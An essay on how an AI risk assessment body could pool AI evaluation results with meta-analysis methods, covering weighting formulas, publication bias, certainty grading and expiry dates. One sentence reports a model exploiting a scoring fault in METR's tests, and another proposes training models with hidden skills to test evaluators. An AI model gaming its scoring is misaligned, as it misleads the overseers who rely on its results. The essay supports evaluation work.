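Removing line-by-line approval takes away only one of the ways governments can apply pressure. They can also withhold funding, refuse to nominate experts or block access to models. The Trump administration blocked access when it told American developers to hold back new systems. The Safety Report and the UN panel have no approval sessions, but the United States kept its distance from both. Ho and colleagues suggest that a Commission whose main concern is legitimacy could still adopt the IPCC's approval process. A panel meant to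 warn governments about a new danger within weeks would be better off without it.

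## How evaluation results could be combined

Medical researchers routinely combine studies that disagree, using a set of statistical methods called meta-analysis. An assessment body for AI could borrow much of its procedure from Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. It would:

1. define the question
2. set rules for which tests count
3. record the model version, harness and elicitation behind each result
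4. check which results are independent
5. combine the results, or explain why it declined to
6. grade its confidence in each finding
7. date the finding and state when it expires.

Researchers already publish meta-analyses of AI studies, though the ones below are about how useful AI is rather than how dangerous.

### Choosing the question and the tests

Cochrane reviewers specify the people, intervention, comparison and outcomes in each question. "Does AI give uplift in biology?" specifies almost none of these. A usable question would be "By how much did access to mid-2025 models raise beginners' success rate at physical laboratory tasks, compared with the internet alone?" *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label, partly because research communities use the word for different questions. *Artificial intelligence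 and biosecurity* recommends separate measurements of finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure.

The body should publish its rules for including tests before it sees any results. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, propose four qualities that could serve as criteria. A result has internal validity if it is true of the test setting, and external validity if it is informative about behaviour elsewhere. A test is reproducible if others get consistent results from the same data and code, and portable if other organisations can easily run it. A secret biology test would do badly on reproducibility and portability, so strict rules would exclude some of the most important evidence. It would be better to admit such tests and give them a lower grade.

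For uplift studies, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) also asks evaluators to explain why they chose their measures and whether subject experts advised them. It warns that employees of AI companies may be more technically skilled than many likely attackers. A body could require all of this information before counting a study.

*Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, advises against excluding studies because of their results. Almost every study differs from the others in some way, so a reviewer who dislikes a result can nearly always find a reason to exclude the study.

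### Recording where a score came from

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a common format for test results. A record includes who ran the test, which model they tested, how they accessed it, the settings they used and how they calculated the score. It can also include the model's individual answers. By May 2026, the collection of these records held more than 200,000 results.

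The service or software that ran the model is unknown or missing in 98% of the records. Even with each of the 31 reporting formats weighted equally, only 23% of results include the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

Individual answers can reveal errors that are not visible in a total score. When Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks, they found that one model's official answers on one benchmark were blank. The official score was zero, but in the rerun the model produced answers, and some were correct. An assessment body would also want to know how long engineers spent on elicitation and whether the model's safeguards were on.

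### Two ways to average

The usual way to combine results is a weighted average in which more precise studies count for more. If study i finds an effect yᵢ with standard error SEᵢ, the fixed-effect formula is:

wᵢ = 1 / SEᵢ²

combined effect = Σ(wᵢ × yᵢ) / Σwᵢ, with standard error 1 / √Σwᵢ

The confidence interval from this formula normally assumes that every study is measuring the same true effect. The random-effects formula allows the true effect to vary between studies. It adds the variance of the true effects, τ², to each study's own variance:

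wᵢ* = 1 / (SEᵢ² + τ²)

The rest of the calculation is the same. *A basic introduction to fixed-effect and random-effects models for meta-analysis* (2010) warns that the models rest on fundamentally different assumptions, although their similar formulas can make them look interchangeable.

Suppose a body has three studies of how much AI raises beginners' success at laboratory tasks. One is real, and in it Hong and colleagues estimated that AI access multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4 (0.74 to 2.62). The other two are invented. Analysts use the logarithms of ratios so that a doubling and a halving are equally far from no effect. The real study's log effect is ln 1.4 ≈ 0.34, and its standard error is (ln 2.62 − ln 0.74) / 3.92 ≈ 0.32.

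| Study | Ratio | Log effect | Standard error | Fixed-effect weight | Random-effects weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology trial (real) | 1.4 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| Study A (invented) | 2.0 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 16.0 | 6.8 |
| Study B (invented) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 | 25.0 | 8.0 |

The fixed-effect average is:

(9.8 × 0.34 + 16 × 0.69 + 25 × 0) / 50.8 ≈ 0.283, with standard error 1 / √50.8 ≈ 0.140

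Converted back to a ratio, this is 1.33, with a 95% interval from 1.01 to 1.75.

For the random-effects average, the analyst first measures how far the studies are from the fixed-effect average:

Q = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − 0.283)² ≈ 4.68

If only chance separated the three studies, Q would be about 2 on average, one less than the number of studies. A standard method turns the excess into an estimate of τ²:

τ² = (4.68 − 2) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ² / Σwᵢ) = 2.68 / 31.5 ≈ 0.085

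The new weights give an average log effect of 0.323 with a standard error of 0.223. The ratio is 1.38, with an interval from 0.89 to 2.14.

The two averages are almost the same, but the fixed-effect interval excludes 1 and the random-effects interval includes it. Using the same three studies, one analyst could report that AI helps beginners and another could report no significant effect.

Random effects is the better choice here, because studies of different models, people and tasks are unlikely to share one true effect. But three studies are too few to estimate reliably how much the true effect varies (τ²). With so few, Deeks and colleagues recommend comparing the earlier interval with the HKSJ interval, which allows for the uncertainty in τ² and runs from 0.56 to 3.39. The HKSJ interval is probably too wide, and the earlier one is probably too narrow. The body should choose its method before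 seeing the data and report the other results alongside. From these three studies, it could say that AI probably helps somewhat, but not that this is established.

### When to decline

A random-effects average can still hide the most important result. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 estimates of how AI assistants affect programmers' productivity. The average gain was 0.33 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58. I², the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain, was 99%.

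The interval of 0.09 to 0.58 applies only to the average effect. The estimated τ² was 0.22, so τ is about 0.47, and roughly 95% of the true effects would lie within 1.96 × 0.47 of the average, between −0.59 and 1.25. These values range from a substantial loss of productivity to a very large gain.

Much of the variation came from the study setting. The average gain was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two were not significantly different from zero. A company that planned around 0.33 would be using a number that matches none of these settings. The same problem would arise if a body averaged results from artificial hacking tests with results from real networks.

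Studies of AI and biology are even harder to combine, because they measure different things. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 from a company trial, and 4.16 for beginners' accuracy in computer-based tasks. The average of these three and the laboratory trial's 1.4 is about 2.4. This average would not be useful to a government, because it mixes written and physical work.

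The list also gives only descriptive ratios for the company trial, and neither formula can assign it a weight without a standard error. A body should put such results in separate rows, organised by what they measure, and explain why it did not average them.

It should still consider small studies. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) was too small to produce statistically significant results, and it recommends that future studies focus on how AI helps people. Such a study adds little to an average but can show where a safeguard might work.

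### Counting one dataset several times

METR's doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days come largely from the same models and tasks. If n equally precise estimates have a correlation of r with one another, the standard error of their average is:

SE × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

Suppose each doubling time had a standard error of 15%. Averaging three independent estimates would reduce the error to 8.7%, but if each pair of estimates had a correlation of 0.9, it would fall only to 14.5%. An analyst who ignored the overlap would greatly overstate the precision. Cochrane therefore forbids double-counting in its reviews. The three fits also cover different periods, so a body should choose the fit whose period suits its question instead of averaging all three.

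Reviewers handle overlapping data in several ways. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026), a meta-analysis of empathy in patient care, dropped studies that had tested two GPT versions on the same dataset. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025) counted two articles about the same study as one study.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, kept all 1,955 results they collected from 420 papers on people working with AI. They used a model with separate terms for variation within and between experiments, so that ten results from one experiment don't count as ten experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

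The body would also need to check for less obvious links between AI safety evaluations. Two evaluations by different organisations may use the same questions, the same human baseline or the same language model as a judge.

### Averaging across harnesses

Batzner and colleagues note that the model LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on the knowledge benchmark MMLU in one harness and 48.8 in another. Averaging the two gives 56.25, which is not the score in either harness. A random-effects formula would treat the gap as unexplained variation, although its cause is known.

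Changing the harness can help one model and hurt another, as it did with two versions of Claude Opus on the CORE-Bench Hard benchmark. A better approach is to compare models within each harness and then combine the differences. If model A leads model B by 6 points in one harness and 4 in another, an average lead of 5 points is meaningful. If A leads in one harness and B leads in the other, the body should report that instead of an average.

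Results for the same metric can also be in different units. Perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text, can be calculated per token or per word. On the same text, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, even though the prediction errors are the same.

### Tests that nobody published

Publication bias arises when a study's results affect whether it is published. The direction of the bias depends on who decides what to publish. Suppose AI access really doubles beginners' success rate, and many small trials estimate this effect with a standard error of 0.3 on the log scale. About 64% of them will find a statistically significant benefit. If journals publish only those trials, the average published ratio will be about 2.4. If companies publish only the other 36%, the average will be about 1.5. A body that averaged either set would get a precise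 but wrong answer, and adding more trials selected in the same way would not correct it.

One warning sign of missing studies is that small studies report larger effects than big ones, because a small study needs a large effect to be statistically significant. Both Vaccaro and colleagues and Maier and colleagues found an imbalance of this kind, yet a standard method for estimating how many studies are missing added none in either case. Maier and colleagues suggest that real differences between studies may explain the imbalance. Vaccaro and colleagues say the method can't fully settle whether studies are missing.

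Statistics are therefore a poor substitute for a list of planned tests. Cochrane requires its reviewers to search registers of medical trials. A body like the IPCC could search the Paris Call's directory in the same way if developers registered their tests there.

Rules for inclusion can cause bias too. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted only peer-reviewed papers in English. In a review of dangerous capabilities, that rule would exclude most company reports. Maier and colleagues included preprints, which made up 8 of their 14 productivity studies, and rated each study's risk of bias. The studies with a lower risk averaged a gain of 0.08, compared with 0.50 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is large enough to justify showing both numbers.

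### Why a success counts for more than a failure

If a team gets a model to break into a secure test network, the model can do it. If another team fails, the model may be incapable, or the team may have used weak prompts, poor tools or too little computing time.

Bayes' rule shows that finding a capability can be much stronger evidence than failing to find it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that a model has the capability. A team finds the capability 60% of the time when it exists, and wrongly reports it 2% of the time when it doesn't. If the team reports the capability, the probability that the model has it rises to about 97%. If the team doesn't, the probability falls only to about 29%.

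P(capable | success) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 97%

P(capable | failure) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 29%

If one team succeeds and another independently fails, the probability is still about 92%. Averaging the two results would make the evidence look evenly balanced and seriously understate the danger.

Failures are even less informative when evaluators make too few attempts. Paskov and colleagues note that a test with low statistical power can miss a meaningful capability. If a model succeeds in 5% of independent attempts, evaluators who make ten attempts have a 60% chance of seeing no success. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

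Whether to average results depends on the question. An average suits questions about how often a model misbehaves in normal use or how much it helps a typical beginner. To judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the body should look for the strongest result that survives checking, since attackers can choose whichever method works best. Jackson and colleagues likewise consider benchmarks most useful as signs that a capability exists, rather than as measures of how likely or harmful its use would be.

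Successes need checking because some are false. The model may have memorised the answer or exploited a fault in the scoring, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. The highest of many noisy scores also tends to be too high. Evaluators should read the transcripts of a surprising success, then repeat the successful method on new tasks.

### Grading the findings

Cochrane grades evidence with a system called GRADE. It has four levels of certainty, which are high, moderate, low and very low. Like the IPCC's confidence levels, they are not probabilities. According to Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021), the starting level depends on the study design. Randomised trials start at high, and other studies usually start at low. Reviewers then lower the grade for any of five reasons:

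- risk of bias, such as many participants dropping out
- imprecision, meaning that the interval is too wide
- inconsistency between studies
- indirectness, when the people, tasks or outcomes differ from those in the question
- publication bias.

Reviewers can also raise the grade of a non-randomised study, for instance if it finds a very large effect.

Cochrane reviewers word their conclusions according to how certain the evidence is, and they give the reason for each grade. One example is whether probiotics prevent diarrhoea in children taking antibiotics. In trials of children under five, those given probiotics had 0.41 times the usual risk (0.29 to 0.55). Reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate because many participants had dropped out, and wrote that probiotics "probably" help. For older children, the ratio was 0.81 (0.53 to 1.21). Reviewers rated that evidence as low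 certainty because of both dropout and imprecision, and wrote that probiotics "may" help.

The same approach could work for AI, though GRADE was designed for medical treatments and would need some adapting. The grades below are illustrative, and another team could reasonably choose one level higher or lower.

| Finding | Grade | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The length of software tasks that leading models can complete has grown exponentially since 2019 | Moderate | Not a randomised comparison, and essentially one dataset, but a huge change that survives reanalysis |
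| The newest models have a 50% time horizon of a particular number of hours | Very low | Too few long tasks, and the treatment of cheating can change the answer 24-fold |
| Mid-2025 models did not triple beginners' success in the laboratory trial's core sequence | Moderate | Randomised, but only nine people succeeded |
| Mid-2025 models helped beginners with a typical laboratory task | Low | Unplanned analysis, and an interval that includes no effect |
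| AI available in autumn 2025 increased expected losses in most of the nine hacking scenarios | Low | Expert judgement, mostly simulated by a language model |
| AI increased those losses by a particular dollar amount | Very low | Wide disagreement about quantities, and no check against actual losses |

Each source gets more than one grade, because the same data can support one statement better than another. A statement such as "The time horizon is reliable" is too vague to grade. The grades also depend on how someone uses the finding. The laboratory trial's grades would fall by at least one level if a government applied its results to trained biologists or 2026 models, because the evidence would be indirect.

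### Giving findings an expiry date

A medical review can remain useful for years because the drug doesn't change, but a finding about AI can stop applying within months. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) cites estimates that a systematic review often takes more than 1,000 person-hours and may take over a year, so it would be impractical for an assessment body to redo every review whenever a developer releases a model.

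It could instead attach a date to each finding, based on how fast the subject changes. If a quantity doubles every D months, the time it takes to grow by a factor of f is:

time = D × log₂ f

With a doubling time of four months, the longest time horizon grows by half in about ten weeks, so a statement about the current record should expire within a few months. The laboratory trial's result will always be true of mid-2025 models, but the claim that current models give similar help should expire when a much stronger generation appears. Some events, such as the correction of a faulty benchmark, should also trigger an early review.

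A cumulative average can hide the need to update an assessment. Maier and colleagues added studies in order of publication and found that the average productivity gain stayed stable as AI models improved. They suggest that better models may not be the main source of gains. That may be right, but a cumulative average responds slowly to new results. If ten old studies average 0.3 and two new ones average 0.6, the equally weighted average of all twelve is 0.35, even though the effect has doubled. An assessment body should also estimate the effect separately for each generation of models.

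Automation could make frequent updates affordable. In the system built by Vaccaro and colleagues, AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the numbers, and repeat this on a schedule. The published results are tied to a data release dated 26 October 2026, so readers can tell which evidence was included. A checking agent from another developer made the same decisions on 90% of abstracts and 83% of full papers, in samples of 30. The researchers call for larger independent audits. The system uses OpenAI's models to assess the papers. This is a minor concern for studies of productivity, but a safety body should not let a company's model grade the evidence about that company's products.

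### A coordinated comparison of AI tests

These methods all use existing tests. Climate scientists also plan their evidence together, by running the same experiments on many models. An AI version would need each developer's model to attempt the same tasks with the same harness, computing budget and number of tries, and then to repeat them with the best elicitation anyone could devise. The first results would allow fair comparisons between models, and the second would show whether a model had reached a capability threshold.

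Every round should also include a few older models with public weights, which don't change. If an old model's score rises from 40% to 46% after organisers update a benchmark, the update probably caused the rise, and they should expect it to have affected newer models' scores too. At least one team should build its own version of an important test, as Korea's and Singapore's institutes did.

AI researchers also need an equivalent of the simulated planets on which climate scientists test their methods. They could train a model to have a hidden skill, then see how often evaluators find it without being told about it. If the evaluators find it in 12 of 20 trials, that would support the 60% detection rate assumed above. Without such a test, nobody knows how strongly a failure to find a capability suggests that the model lacks it.

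The organisers would also need evidence from outside the tests, because models can agree with one another and still be wrong about the world. The nearest equivalents to thermometer readings in climate science are trials with people and records of real incidents. Such evidence matters even more for risk models. Jackson and colleagues suggest averaging several risk models with a method from weather forecasting that gives more weight to models that have predicted more accurately. Weather forecasters can check their models' accuracy every day, but models of AI catastrophes have no track record yet. Until they do, a body should publish the full range of their estimates instead of claiming to know how much weight each model deserves.

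The tests themselves would probably be affordable. Testing five models with two harnesses and three computing budgets on 200 tasks, with five attempts at each, would take 30,000 runs. At an assumed $10 per run, that would cost $300,000, less than a sixth of the cost of the biology trial. Long tasks and work by human experts would add much more. Access would be harder to arrange, because developers would have to provide models before release and switch off some safeguards. They would also have to agree before the first run that the results would be published. Otherwise, a developer could withdraw after seeing a bad score, which would bring publication bias back into the results.
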